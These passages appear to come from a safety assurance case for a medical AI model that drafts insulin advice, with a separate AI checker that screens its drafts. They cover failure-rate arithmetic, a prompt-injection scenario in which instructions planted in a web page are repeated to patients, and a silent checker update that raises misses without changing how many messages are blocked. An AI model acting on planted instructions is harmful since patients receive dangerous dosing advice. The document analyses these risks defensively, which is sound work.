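### A tenfold stricter harm limit

If misses are allowed to cause serious harm only once in 10,000 days, the required PFD falls to 0.0004. The plain formula then requires 11,511 drafts, about six months of work for one clinician, which a determined company could manage. The case still fails because patients outside the tested conditions contribute 0.001 to the PFD and shared record errors another 0.0012, so even a perfect checker would leave the total at more than five times the required value. The company would have to verify each patient's insulin and recent doses far more reliably, or stop the assistant from writing most of the dangerous drafts. The emergency instructions would also have to prevent more than nine in ten of the hospital visits that might follow an urgent false block, instead of a third.

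### A malicious user

The PFD is 1 against an attacker who has found a message that always gets through. If each such message has a one in four chance of causing serious harm, four of them use up the allowance for 1,000 days. If an attacker planted instructions in a web page and the assistant repeated them to 100 patients, we would expect 25 serious harms. Testing more ordinary drafts cannot cover this case, so the top claim excludes attackers.

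The company can make that exclusion less troubling by limiting what an attacker can reach. If the assistant reads no web pages or uploaded files, and nothing one patient writes can affect another's conversation, an attacker can mostly get bad advice only for themselves. The company still needs the separate claim about testers' effort, described earlier, to cover patients who want permission to skip insulin.

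### An unannounced model update

Suppose the company rents the checker and the supplier replaces it overnight. In Ghafouri's results, Gemma 3 27B and MedGemma 27B, a version tuned for medicine, both raised false alarms on 3% of correct runs. But the medical version missed 22% of errors, compared with 15% for the general version, and failed to flag four of nine tenfold overdoses, all of which the general version caught. Switching from the general version to the medical one would hardly have changed the number of blocked messages, so nobody watching only that number would have noticed the difference.

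If an update raised the insulin checker's miss rate on the harder drafts by the same seven percentage points, from 0.0045 to about 0.075, the PFD would rise to 0.032. Misses would then cause serious harm about once in 125 days, eight times the allowed rate. The dose limit would still stop tenfold overdoses, whichever model was running.

If the company reran a few hundred stored drafts each morning, it would probably see about 20 changed verdicts on the first day and could suspend the service. It would have encountered roughly one dangerous draft by then. Without that check, it would learn of the change only from planted drafts or injured patients, and until then its assurance case would describe a model no longer in use.
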